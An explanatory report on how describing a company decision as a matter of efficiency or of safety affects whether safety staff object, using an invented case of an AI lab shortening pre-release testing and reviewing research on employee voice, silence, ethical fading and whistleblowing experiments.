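# How the framing of company decisions affects whether safety staff object

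## Framing, voice and silence: the background

When managers announce a decision, they also convey, openly or through their choice of words, what kind of question it is. For example, they can present closing a factory as a question of wages or of what happens to a town. Social scientists call this kind of description a frame, and experiments have shown that frames can change what people choose. In a company, safety staff are the employees whose job includes finding, measuring or limiting harm from the company's products. Are they less likely to object to a risky decision when managers present it as a question of speed, cost and paperwork than when managers present it as a question of safety?

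### One decision, two memos

The following case is invented. An AI company tests each new model for four weeks before release. Its safety staff spend that time trying to find out whether the model will, for example, help a user build a weapon or deceive the people supervising it. A senior manager wants to cut the four weeks to one, and writes to the staff:

> *Subject: evaluation turnaround.* Pre-release testing takes four weeks and is now the longest item on the launch schedule. Some tests overlap, and two teams sit idle during testing. Starting with the next model, we want results in one week. Please tell me by Thursday which tests we can merge, automate or drop.

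The same manager could have written:

> *Subject: undetected risk at release.* We test for four weeks to find dangerous behavior before customers do. I propose to test the next model for one week. We will probably miss some things that we would have found in four. Please tell me by Thursday how much of that risk we should accept, and why.

Both memos announce the same cut, and every sentence in both could be true. But readers of the turnaround memo think about calendars, overlaps and idle colleagues, while readers of the risk memo think about what a model might do to people.

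Different people also have standing to reply to each memo. Engineers who run the testing software know which tests overlap. A specialist in biological weapons probably does not, and if she answers the turnaround memo by writing that no test should be cut, she seems to be changing the subject. But she is the obvious person to answer the risk memo.

The framing also affects who has the burden of proof. Under the turnaround memo, whoever wants to keep a test has to show that it is not a duplicate, while under the risk memo, whoever wants the cut has to show that one week is enough. Whichever side has to prove its case is likely to lose, because nobody can say in advance what a skipped test would have found.

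None of this makes the turnaround memo dishonest. Three of the four weeks may really be duplication, in which case objecting would be a mistake. The risk memo also omits the downsides of delay, and a company that wrote only such memos might keep worthless tests indefinitely.

### What a frame is

The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice, find meaningful and remember. People use frames to define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, though not every frame covers all four. In the turnaround memo, the problem is delay, the cause is overlapping tests, and the remedy is fewer tests. In the risk memo, the problem is dangerous behavior that nobody has found, and the remedy is undecided.

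An efficiency frame presents a decision as a matter of speed, cost, duplication, headcount or regulatory burden, while a safety frame presents the same decision as a matter of possible harm to people.

Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the programs were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose one that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 percent chose the same program when it was described as one in which 400 people would die.

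Kahneman and Tversky's two versions contain the same facts, whereas the company memos contain different ones. The turnaround memo mentions idle teams, and the risk memo mentions missed dangers. Another of Entman's examples is closer to the memos. In surveys, a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health. Most people used the considerations they found in the question. But Entman adds that someone with strong civil-liberties convictions might reject mandatory testing however the question was worded. Safety staff may well have similarly strong convictions about safety, so effects found in the general public may not carry over to them.

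Entman puts as much weight on what a frame leaves out as on what it includes. He observes that in the American debate before the Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war soon or sanctions first with war likely later, and anyone who argued for negotiation fell outside the bounds of acceptable discussion. The staff who receive the turnaround memo are in a similar position, because they may argue about which tests to drop, but the memo doesn't include the option of dropping none.

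*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies this line of thought to an AI company. It argues that organizational language gives some actors legitimacy and limits what "responsible development" can look like. The word "safety" is not necessarily a cure, since in the study's interpretation OpenAI's executives used it mainly for catastrophic risks and so deflected attention from nearer concerns such as lost jobs. This interpretation is based on texts and public statements, which cannot show whether anyone kept quiet as a result.

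### Voice, silence and related terms

Researchers call speaking up at work "voice". Krenz and Burtscher (2020), in *Investigating voice in action teams*, quote an influential definition from a 2014 review by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison. Voice is "informal and discretionary communication by an employee" of ideas, concerns or information about problems, to people who might be able to act, "with the intent to bring about improvement or change". Researchers agree on the term less than the definition's influence suggests, and only two-thirds of the 26 studies that Krenz and Burtscher reviewed, mostly of medical teams, defined voice at all.

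"Discretionary" fits safety staff awkwardly, because the company pays them partly to raise problems. A tester exercises voice in Morrison's sense when she tells the manager, unasked, that one week is too short, but not when she files a report that her job requires.

Silence means withholding a concern or idea. Morrison's 2014 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, does not count employees as silent if they have nothing to say. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, draws the same line and adds that people who agree aloud while privately disagreeing do count as silent. So a tester who thinks the cut in the turnaround memo is reckless, but replies only with two helpful pages on which tests to merge, is silent about that concern.

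The difference between silence and having nothing to say sounds like a quibble until someone counts. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Walking the Plank*, did so in a laboratory. In one of their studies a research assistant tested an idea for a bench by sitting on a plank that looked too weak to hold a person. The researchers recorded whether participants, nearly all of them students, raised a concern, and asked them whether they had felt one. Of the 68 people with complete data, 48 said nothing. Only 16 of those 48 had a concern and withheld it; the other 32 felt none. An observer who took all 48 for frightened or resigned would have been wrong about two-thirds of them, and encouraging those people to speak up would have achieved little, because they had no worry to report. (Eight participants spoke up without feeling concerned, perhaps out of caution.)

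Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, combined earlier studies and found a weak average correlation between voice and silence (about −0.15, where −1 would make them exact opposites). Voice was more closely related to employees' belief that they could have an impact, and silence to a lack of psychological safety. A study that measures only how often safety staff speak up may therefore miss how much they hold back.

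In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined psychological safety as a belief shared by team members that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members therefore expect that no one will embarrass or punish them for speaking up. The term does not refer to the safety of products. Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness, since a close-knit group can suppress disagreement, and from permissiveness.

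Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organization. It only partly overlaps with voice. Morrison (2023), in *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later*, limits voice to upward communication within the organization, which excludes reports to regulators or journalists.

Finally, a policy position can be a rule that a company sets for itself, such as four weeks of testing before release, or a stand that it takes on public laws and politics, such as opposing a bill that would make the four weeks compulsory. A tester clearly has standing to comment on the testing rule, but if she comments on the bill, her employer may reply that lobbying is not part of her job.

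Several AI developers publish internal rules of this sort as "frontier safety frameworks", which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do about the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a change to OpenAI's framework, under which the company would "deprioritize safety drills" in favor of "a more durable approach" of continuously attacking and assessing its own safeguards. The new approach may be better, but the wording presents fewer drills as an improvement in method, and readers have to ask for themselves what the drills might have caught.

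### Three steps from problem to response

An objection can change a decision only if someone notices a safety problem, someone raises it, and someone with power over the decision listens. Framing could interfere with any of these steps.

Framing could keep people from seeing the problem. A tester busy with overlaps may never ask what a one-week test would miss. Psychologists call one version of this ethical fading, in which people stop noticing the moral side of a decision. People do seem more likely to speak up when they perceive danger. When Noort and colleagues lowered the stated load limit of their plank to 30 kilograms and had the assistant walk across it, the share of participants who felt concerned rose from 42 to 68 percent, and the share who spoke up rose from 29 to 44 percent. They had changed the apparent danger as well as the task, so this did not test framing, but it suggests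 that anything that makes people less aware of danger will also make them less likely to object.

A frame could also discourage objections from people who see the problem. Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which offers suggestions, from prohibitive voice, which warns of problems. According to Morrison's 2014 review, psychological safety matters more for warnings than for suggestions. Her 2023 review reports that warning makes speakers more anxious, while suggesting makes them proud. The turnaround memo is a request for suggestions, so an objection to it would be an unrequested warning. The manager might receive a dozen replies and wrongly conclude that the staff are content.

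The last step is listening, which can fail even when someone has noticed a danger and spoken up. In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) use "safety listening" for the way people respond to a safety concern, and one of their examples is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned before the 1986 launch that the failure of a joint seal could cost lives. Managers understood the warning and waived it, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing seven. Accounts of such cases still tend to fault the speaker. After the 1977 runway collision on Tenerife, which killed 583 people, commentators focused on a flight engineer who had voiced his doubt too weakly. Krenz and Burtscher point out that the captain, who failed to respond adequately, received much less attention as a listener.

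Listening well to a concern means taking it up and dealing with it, which can include disagreeing. Pandolfo and colleagues write that a good listener may have to disagree with a junior doctor who proposes a wrong diagnosis. A manager who asked for time savings may instead treat a warning about missed dangers as stalling, or pass it to whoever runs the schedule. Such responses can lead staff to stop raising concerns. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) argues that when organizations repeatedly reframe, reroute or dismiss ethical observations from technical staff, silence becomes a rational adaptation.

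### The rival answers

The question is whether safety staff object less to a decision framed around efficiency than to the same decision framed around safety. They might, because they miss the problem, feel that it is not theirs to raise, or raise it without result.

But wording may matter very little. In the standard account, described in Morrison's 2014 review, people speak up when they think it will change something and will not harm them. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, accordingly distinguishes silence out of fear from silence out of futility. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) applies similar ideas to AI companies and points to performance pressure, hierarchy and institutional incentives. If these are the real causes of silence, the risk memo would draw as few objections as the turnaround memo, and rewriting memos would not help.

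Staff may instead see through the framing, because they know what the tests are for. A memo about turnaround might even irritate them into objecting harder than they would have to a frank question about risk.

These answers can also be true at the same time, whether of different people or of one person. For example, an employee who is afraid to object may be relieved when a memo gives her no reason to.

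Experiments are the best means of separating them, because researchers can describe the same decision in different words to randomly chosen groups. However, participants often judge invented decisions that cannot affect their careers. Surveys reach real employees and can ask for their reasons, but people report their own conduct poorly: about one in five of Noort and colleagues' participants misreported whether they had spoken up about the plank. Standard questionnaires also do not ask about raising misconduct or fraud, as Morrison acknowledged in a 2023 review. Recordings, such as those from cockpits, preserve what people said and how others responded, but not worries that nobody voiced. Accident investigators can reconstruct a decision in great detail, but they start from disasters and seldom examine the times when the same language did no harm. Company documents and testimony can establish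 which words managers used, but documents rarely show how staff would have answered a different memo, and witnesses who offer an opinion on this often have a stake in the answer.

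## How an efficiency frame could silence objections

A tester who reads the turnaround memo and raises no objection may not have thought about danger. Or she may have thought about it and decided that it was not her place to object, or that objecting would be pointless or would hurt her. Social scientists have theories about each possibility, but they developed these theories mostly with negotiators and ordinary employees in mind, so applying them to people whose job is to look for hazards takes some guesswork.

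### The danger drops out of view

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, attribute unethical decisions by people with decent principles to self-deception. When self-interest conflicts with principle, as it often does, someone who avoids noticing the principle can follow her interest and still believe that she is a good person. They call the result ethical fading. In their account, something in the surroundings triggers the self-deception, which makes the person less likely to see that a decision involves ethics. She treats it as a business or legal matter instead.

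Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, define fading with less stress on self-deception. They say the ethical elements disappear behind other issues that matter more for the goal at hand. For readers of the turnaround memo, the goal is the launch date, which overlapping tests and idle teams obviously affect.

Tenbrunsel and Messick list four things that make self-deception easier. The first is euphemism, such as "right sizing" for layoffs or "collateral damage" for civilian deaths. "Evaluation turnaround" is milder, but it also refers to how long the tests take and leaves out their purpose. The second is the slippery slope. A cut from four weeks to one is conspicuous, but a series of two- or three-day cuts might not be, because each would look much like the one before. The third is that people misjudge causes, partly because they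 find harmful omissions more acceptable than harmful acts, and saying nothing about a memo is an omission. The fourth is that people see the world only from their own position and mistake that view for an objective one.

If a tester is silent because of fading, promising her anonymity would achieve nothing, but asking her directly what a one-week test might miss could bring the concern back to mind.

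The theory fits safety staff imperfectly. It explains how people overlook their own misconduct when they gain from it, but the tester is judging someone else's proposal and gains little from the cut beyond her colleagues' goodwill. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel have extended the theory to people who judge others, such as corporate boards, auditing firms and credit-rating agencies, according to *Ethical Fading*, a summary of their argument by the law firm Cooley. But companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to look too closely. A safety team with secure jobs and a separate budget has less reason to overlook problems.

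Deadlines may matter as much as wording. In an experiment that Rees and colleagues cite, negotiators who faced a loss were more likely to lie than those who faced a gain, but only under time pressure. Both invented memos set a Thursday deadline for an answer, so if haste causes fading, it could happen with the risk memo too.

Fading is also easy to confuse with other processes. Codreanu (2026), in *Ethical Fading as Systemic Vulnerability*, separates it from moral disengagement, in which people notice the problem and then talk themselves out of it, and from normalization of deviance, in which an organization gets used to a problem through repetition. Rees and colleagues offer as a case of fading a trader who knew of Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund. He recalled that everyone had wondered how it could produce such steady returns, and that "you'd stop yourself from wondering". By Codreanu's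 distinction, this example looks doubtful, because the trader must have noticed something if he remembers stopping himself from wondering about it.

### The frame determines the reasoning

An earlier paper, *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), proposes two effects to explain why participants in its experiments cooperated less under a weak penalty than under no penalty. The signaling effect is that a cue in the situation, such as a penalty, influences what kind of decision people think they are making. The processing effect is that people then reason in a way that suits that kind of decision. For example, the size of the penalty may matter to someone who sees the decision as a business one but not to someone who sees it as an ethical one.

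The subject line of the turnaround memo cues testers to treat the decision as one about scheduling. A tester who does so will compare hours and results. Suppose one test of whether a model will help with biological weapons uses sixty hours of computing time and has found nothing in the last three models. That is a good reason to drop the test to save time, but a weak one from a safety standpoint, because tests for a rare danger will usually produce a run of clean results even when the danger is real.

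This tester still considers the danger, but she treats it as a cost and has estimated that cost to be low. The 1999 model therefore predicts that the frame would change what staff write as well as how many object. Some would mention the risk, but only as one cost among several, and a manager could read their replies without realizing that anyone was worried.

If the model is right, small penalties meant to protect safety could also undermine it. A team that loses two percent of its bonus for skipping a test may treat that loss as the price of skipping it. This is an extrapolation from laboratory games, and a large enough penalty would presumably deter people however they saw the decision.

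### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Employees also carry around rules about when it is proper to speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, identified such rules through interviews at a large corporation, and then used surveys to see how widely people held them and whether they helped to predict silence. They did, over and above other known causes. The rules discouraged even suggestions that would plainly have helped the company. Five of them became survey measures:

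- People who created a process, or who run it, take offense when others suggest changes.
- Nobody should raise an issue without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should expose the boss's problems in front of the boss's own superiors.
- The boss should hear bad news in private before anyone raises it in a group.
- Pointing out problems harms a person's career.

Breaking such a rule may not feel frightening. Detert and Edmondson write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*).

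An efficiency frame probably does the most harm through the rule about data and solutions. The tester suspects that one week is too short, but she can't say what she would have found in the other three. The manager who wrote the turnaround memo wants a list of tests to merge, automate or drop, and a worry alone looks like poor preparation next to such a list. The manager who wrote the risk memo admitted not knowing how much risk to accept, so a hunch with reasons is an appropriate reply.

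The other four rules depend much less on wording. A tester who criticizes the plan in front of the manager's superiors makes the manager look bad under either memo, and perhaps more so under the risk memo, because criticism then comes close to accusing the manager of endangering people. So if these rules explain most silence, rewriting the memo would lead staff to raise only some of the objections they now withhold.

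Teams can share such rules. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations in Portugal. Differences between teams accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in how strongly people held the rules. Employees who held them more strongly reported more silence, out of both fear and resignation, even when the researchers controlled for how open managers were to criticism. The survey can't establish that the rules caused the silence, since people who have kept quiet for years may adopt rules that justify it.

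Knoll and colleagues also argue that people can know they hold such a belief without noticing that it affects what they do. A tester might agree, if asked, that people should not raise half-formed worries, and still not realize that this belief is why she said nothing on Thursday.

### Shared beliefs that speaking up is useless or dangerous

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) puts much of the blame on senior management when information about problems goes missing across a whole organization. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the theory, also by Morrison and Milliken, describes top managers who fear negative feedback, particularly from subordinates. Many of these managers also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore seldom ask for criticism and resist it when it comes.

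Employees talk about objecting and conclude together that it is risky or not worth the effort. They may exaggerate the risk. For example, if a colleague dissents and then misses a promotion, employees may connect the two events even if they are unrelated. Managers may interpret the resulting silence as agreement.

The belief that objecting is useless seems to be common. In a study by Milliken and two colleagues, described in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, most of 40 employees at knowledge companies had concerns, some about ethics, that they had not raised with their supervisors. Their third most common reason was that they believed speaking up would make no difference.

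In this theory the wording of one memo matters little, because employees formed their expectations long before it arrived. But Morrison and Milliken also suggest that silence is more likely in companies that pursue a low-cost strategy, because managers who emphasize control find dissent more threatening. Such companies presumably also produce more memos about turnaround. Someone comparing companies would then find that efficiency language and silence occur together, and might blame the language when the strategy had caused both. Only a comparison within the same company, or an experiment, can rule this out.

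The theory does leave one role for the frame, which is to affect how managers interpret objections. Morrison and Milliken write that managers may attribute employees' objections to a change to self-interest or a failure to understand it. An efficiency frame makes self-interest easy to believe. When managers are asking which tests are redundant, a safety team that defends all of them looks as if it is protecting its own jobs.

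### Who may object, and who has to prove the case

The way companies divide up work may also help explain how an efficiency frame silences objections. This is an inference rather than an established theory, and it could apply even when staff see the problem and are not afraid to raise it.

Companies assign decisions to departments according to what the decisions seem to be about. If a company treats cutting the four weeks of testing as a launch-schedule problem, the product team calls the meeting, decides what evidence to look at and invites the safety team to comment. Finance also has a say if the cut needs a budget estimate. The safety team still has its expertise, but it does not run the discussion. If the same cut had been presented as a change in acceptable risk, the safety team would have called the meeting.

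When an efficiency frame moves a decision about testing to a different meeting, it also moves the burden of proof from the product team to the safety team. This matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever has to prove their case then loses. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence is clear enough to settle only two out of ten disputes. Moving the burden could then reverse the outcome of the other eight, even though nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

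The Challenger launch comes close to a real example. The night before it, the engineers recommended a postponement. In Tenbrunsel's account, quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), the contractor's managers were asked to make a "management decision" and chose to launch. Tenbrunsel believes that this label helped obscure the ethical question of saving lives. The events also fit another reading, in which calling it a management decision entitled the managers to answer, rather than the engineers, who were the authorities on whether a seal would hold.

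### How small losses add up

All of these mechanisms work on one or more of the three steps from problem to response, and their effects multiply. The chance that a given employee's concern registers with someone who can act on it is

P(notice) × P(speak, if noticed) × P(heard, if spoken).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that under a safety frame a tester has a 0.9 chance of noticing the problem, a 0.6 chance of speaking if she notices, and a 0.7 chance that someone listens if she speaks. The chance that all three happen is about 0.38. If an efficiency frame lowers each of the three to 0.5, the combined chance falls to 0.125, about a third of what it was, even though none of the three fell by as much as half.

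A company can also use the calculation to help decide where to intervene. Starting from the efficiency frame, restoring only the chance of noticing to 0.9 raises the total from 0.125 to 0.225. Restoring only listening raises it to 0.175, and restoring only speaking raises it to 0.15. With these numbers, a company that only encouraged people to speak up would be working on the least useful step, though other starting numbers would give a different order.

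Companies usually have more than one reviewer, which makes an objection more likely if the reviewers judge independently. For example, if ten independent reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

But reviewers who have all read the same memo do not judge independently. Suppose that half the time the memo keeps all ten from seeing a problem, and that the rest of the time each has a 20 percent chance of objecting. The average reviewer still objects 10 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one objection is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45 percent. Adding reviewers could not raise it above 50 percent, because half the time none of them would see the problem.

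Asking someone who has not read the memo would help more than adding an eleventh reviewer who reads it with the others. The eleventh reviewer would raise the chance of an objection by only about one percentage point, to 46 percent. An outsider who is no sharper on average than the rest, but who has an independent 10 percent chance of objecting, would raise it to 50 percent.

With the same numbers, if all ten reviewers say nothing, the probability that the memo has blinded them is 0.5 divided by 0.554, or about 90 percent. A manager would therefore be badly wrong to treat their silence as ten separate endorsements.

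### Why the effect could run the other way

An efficiency frame might also make objecting easier. A tester who tells her manager that a plan could get people killed is making a serious charge, so she needs to be right. If she writes instead that a one-week test will probably lead to an expensive recall, she is offering help the manager asked for. She breaks fewer unspoken rules and accuses nobody, and she may get the same three weeks back. On this view, employees would be more willing to make such arguments, whether or not managers found them more persuasive. The risk memo, by contrast, might make the stakes so plain that only the boldest employees would reply.

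Only some concerns can be expressed as costs, though. A finance team can estimate the cost of a recall, but not the cost of a small chance that a model helps someone make a weapon. A tester who has to put that risk in dollars may give up or produce a number that nobody believes.

Safety specialists may also be hard to distract with an efficiency frame. Weber, Kopelman and Messick suggest in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas* that people facing a decision ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A memo can change how the situation looks to readers without changing who they are. Someone who has spent ten years looking for ways systems fail may look for them in a scheduling memo too.

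There are two reasons to doubt that training is enough. First, Tenbrunsel and Messick argue that ethics courses do little good because people who behave badly usually know the principles already but fail to see that they apply. The same could be true of a tester who knows a lot about biological weapons but reads the memo as a question about scheduling. Second, experts can get used to the hazard they are watching. Codreanu retells the sociologist Diane Vaughan's history of the Challenger's seals, in which over about a decade NASA's engineers and managers took each flight that survived some erosion of the seals as evidence that the design could tolerate it. Some engineers still asked for a delay the night before the launch, so the habituation was not complete, but it had gone on for years among people NASA employed to understand the hardware.

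### Observations that would tell the mechanisms apart

The theories differ in what silent staff should say about themselves, and in what would get them to object.

| Mechanism | What a silent tester might say | What should bring the objection back |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical fading | "I didn't think of it as a safety issue." | A direct question about danger |
| Signaling and processing | "I thought about the risk, and it wasn't worth three weeks." | Presenting the decision as a safety matter before anyone counts hours |
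| Unspoken rules | "I had a worry, but no data." | An explicit request for unproven worries |
| Organizational silence | "Nobody listens to that here." | Managers who visibly act on earlier objections |
| Standing and burden of proof | "That was the product team's call." | Giving the safety team the decision, or making supporters of the cut prove that it is safe |

Asking people afterwards is an unreliable way to learn why they did not object. According to Rees and colleagues, people remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was. A tester who noticed the danger and kept quiet may later believe that she never noticed it, particularly if someone got hurt. Someone who talked herself out of a worry may honestly report that she had none. In both cases, an interviewer would record fading when the actual cause was fear or rationalization. People also cannot report the unspoken rules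 at work if they do not notice them.

It would be better to record concerns before anyone has a reason to revise them. Researchers could send each memo to a random half of a safety team and have everyone privately write down their worries about the plan before replying. If readers of the turnaround memo list fewer dangers, the frame is affecting what they notice. If both groups list the same dangers but the turnaround memo's readers leave more of them out of their replies, the frame is affecting what they are willing to say.

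A second comparison could then show why staff held back. If the missing dangers appear in anonymous replies, staff were probably afraid of the consequences. If they appear only after the manager says that safety staff can veto the cut, staff more likely thought they had no standing to object. If both memos produce the same private lists and the same replies, the wording isn't keeping that team quiet.

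## Experiments on business and ethical frames

No published experiment appears to have compared how often safety staff object to the same risky decision when it is described in two different ways. Some researchers have prompted people to think in business or ethical terms and measured whether they cooperated or lied. Others have measured whether people report a colleague or speak up about a danger, but without comparing business and ethical frames. Combining the two sets of findings takes some guesswork.

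### Weak penalties and the frames people choose

Tenbrunsel and Messick based their 1999 studies on social dilemmas. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which a person always gains by not cooperating, always harms others by doing so, and causes more total harm than she gains. One of the 1999 scenarios involved an industry that emitted toxic gases and faced possible legislation to limit them. A company in that industry saves money by polluting, whatever its competitors do, but exposes other people to the gases.

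Weak penalties reduced cooperation in the first two studies. The second study also suggested that penalties led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. The third supported the idea of a processing effect.

*It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2021), a later set of experiments on the same two frames, reports that 96 percent of participants answered "business" or "ethical" when asked what kind of decision the emissions scenario involved. The other options included legal, environmental and personal decisions, and a blank to fill in. At most 4 percent can have called it a safety decision, although the scenario was about toxic gas.

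The 1999 studies leave it uncertain whether the frame caused the change in cooperation, because a penalty changes people's incentives as well as their frame. People who called the decision ethical cooperated more, but they may have already been more cooperative, or may have picked the label that suited their choice.

*It's Just Business* describes an experiment by Batson and Moran (1999) that is closer to the two memos because it framed the decision itself. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person social dilemma. They cooperated less when the researchers called it a "business transaction", but feeling empathy for the other player reduced this drop.

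### Lying about an $87 pot

Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann tried to create the frames experimentally. In their first study, 219 people recruited online divided an imaginary $87 with an imaginary recipient, who had to accept any offer and knew only that the pot held between $5 and $90. Each participant chose how much to give and told the recipient how large the pot was. Participants could therefore lie to make a low offer look fair. Someone who offered $30 and said that the pot held $60, for example, would appear to be splitting it evenly.

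Before the game, most participants watched one of three one-minute commercials from the same company. The business commercial advertised a large screen that would make offices more productive. The ethical one showed a woman using technology to help children communicate and encouraged viewers to think about how they could help others. The general one showed people using their phones socially. A fourth group watched no commercial.

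| Group | Average understatement of the pot |
|---|---|
| Ethical commercial | $5.76 |
| Business commercial | $15.25 |
| No commercial | $16.09 |
| General commercial | $19.25 |

The business and ethical groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. Answers varied widely within each group, which suggests that many people told the truth while some lied heavily.

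People who watched nothing lied about as much as those who watched the business commercial, so the ethical frame reduced dishonesty and the business frame had little effect. If safety staff respond in the same way, the turnaround memo does not silence anyone who would otherwise have objected, but the risk memo would draw out objections that an ordinary memo would not. A company would then gain nothing by telling its managers to stop writing about turnaround unless their memos also mentioned the danger.

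The study was too small to show that the business frame has no effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size, the business frame could have raised the average understatement by $9 or lowered it by $11. The commercials also differed in more than their frames, and a film about helping children may simply put people in a generous mood.

Safety staff may also approach a decision differently from people recruited online. Kopelman and colleagues describe research in which people with cooperative motives tended to judge behavior as good or bad, while individualists judged it by what works. How people frame a decision therefore depends partly on their own motives. If safety specialists look for danger without being prompted, the risk memo would add little for them, and the turnaround memo could do real damage by drawing them away from their usual way of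 thinking. The experiment cannot settle this because it did not recruit safety specialists.

### What people think about under each frame

The second study in *It's Just Business* examined people's thought processes. Students at an American university spent a minute describing a picture of a stack of money, the tablets of the Ten Commandments or a fish, and then played the same game. The money group lied more than the Ten Commandments group, as expected, but this time the difference was only marginally significant. The money group also lied more than the fish group, by an estimated $5.66, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

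When questioned after the game, students in the business frame reported more cost-benefit thinking and less concern for the other person. They also thought less abstractly about the decision. Psychologists call this level of abstraction construal level. At a high (abstract) level, a person thinks about why she is doing something, and at a low (concrete) level, she thinks about how to do it. The turnaround memo encourages concrete thinking because its readers have to decide which tests to merge by Thursday.

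Cost-benefit thinking and concern for others each statistically accounted for part of the difference in lying (about $2.50 and $3.50), but construal level did not clearly do so.

The questions about the students' thinking were a weak point. The researchers measured cost-benefit thinking by asking whether the decision would make the student more successful and serve her interests, which sounds more like selfishness than calculation. Answers to the two questions about abstract thinking correlated at only 0.25, so those questions may not have measured the same thing. Because the students answered after playing, some may have described their thinking in a way that fitted what they had just done.

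The last three studies avoid some of these problems, because in them the researchers changed how people thought instead of asking about it. Participants first wrote about what goes into a business decision or an ethical one, and completed words such as "profit" or "virtue". Then came a second task:

- In the first of these studies (137 people), half of the participants wrote a short analysis of the costs and benefits to themselves. This increased lying under the ethical frame but made no significant difference under the business frame.
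- In the second (151 people), participants wrote about how their decision would affect either themselves alone or both themselves and the recipient. Under the business frame, those who considered the recipient lied less. Under the ethical frame it made no significant difference.
- In the third (210 people), participants described what they might be doing next Monday or on a Monday two years away, since thinking about the distant future tends to be more abstract. Under the business frame, those who wrote about the distant Monday lied less. Again there was no significant difference under the ethical frame.

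If these results hold up, a good frame is easy to undo. A manager who sends the risk memo with a form that has one column for costs and another for benefits might lose much of what the memo had gained. But the participants considered only costs and benefits to themselves, so a form that counted harm to the public might work differently. The second result is more encouraging, because a single question about the other person made people in a business frame more honest.

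All three studies warrant caution. Their samples were modest, and the results of the last two only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. An endnote in *It's Just Business* also mentions earlier studies, left out of the paper, that failed to support a separate prediction that people in a business frame would be more concerned with themselves.

### Fairness, loyalty and reporting a colleague

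Lying to a stranger about money is very different from keeping quiet about a colleague's plan. Experiments on whistleblowing are closer to the second situation, but they compare fairness and loyalty frames rather than business and ethical ones.

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue that reporting someone is fair but can also be disloyal. In the first of their five studies, 83 people said how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who valued fairness over loyalty were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28).

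The researchers then tried to change which value people had in mind. Participants wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who wrote in favor of fairness were more willing to report, averaging 4.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for those who wrote in favor of loyalty. The researchers repeated the experiment but presented the essays and the questions as two separate studies, so that fewer people would guess the purpose. The gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.36 standard deviations.

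The essays had their largest effect when the offender was a relative or friend and no significant effect when the offender was a stranger. This may matter for safety teams, because they often eat lunch with the people whose plans they criticize. The turnaround memo also implicitly appeals to loyalty by mentioning that two teams sit idle during testing, since a tester who objects keeps those colleagues waiting.

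In another study, 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as a stronger motive than loyalty (7.98 against 4.72 out of 10), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher than fairness (7.55 against 4.51). Participants may have remembered their motives as better than they were, since loyalty is a more flattering reason for silence than fear.

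The final study by Waytz and colleagues measured behavior. They asked 157 online workers to write about either fairness or loyalty among fellow workers, then showed them a typing task that a previous worker had supposedly done badly. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to say that the worker had broken the rules and that the researchers should block him from future studies (4.36 on a seven-point scale, versus 3.72 for the loyalty group).

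Even there, the researchers asked every participant directly for a judgment, which removed one of the main obstacles to objecting. Safety staff who receive the turnaround memo have to bring up the danger without being asked.

### Abstract thinking and whistleblowing

Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook employee who accused the company of allowing politicians to misuse its platform, said she was caught "between my loyalties to the company and my loyalties to the world". Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) discuss this remark in *Conflicting Loyalties* and argue that a whistleblower may be torn between loyalty to a nearby group and loyalty to a larger one, such as society. Because larger groups are more abstract, they predicted that abstract thinking would make people more willing to report, mainly when they were also thinking about loyalty.

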